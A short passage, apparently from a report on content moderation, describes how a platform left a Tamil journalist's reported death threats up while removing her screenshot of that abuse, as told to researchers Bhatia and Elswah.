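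A platform can fail to remove abuse against someone and also wrongly remove that person's own posts. A Tamil journalist told Bhatia and Elswah that she had reported death threats in Tamil and that the platform found no violation. When she posted a screenshot of the abuse, the platform took the screenshot down.
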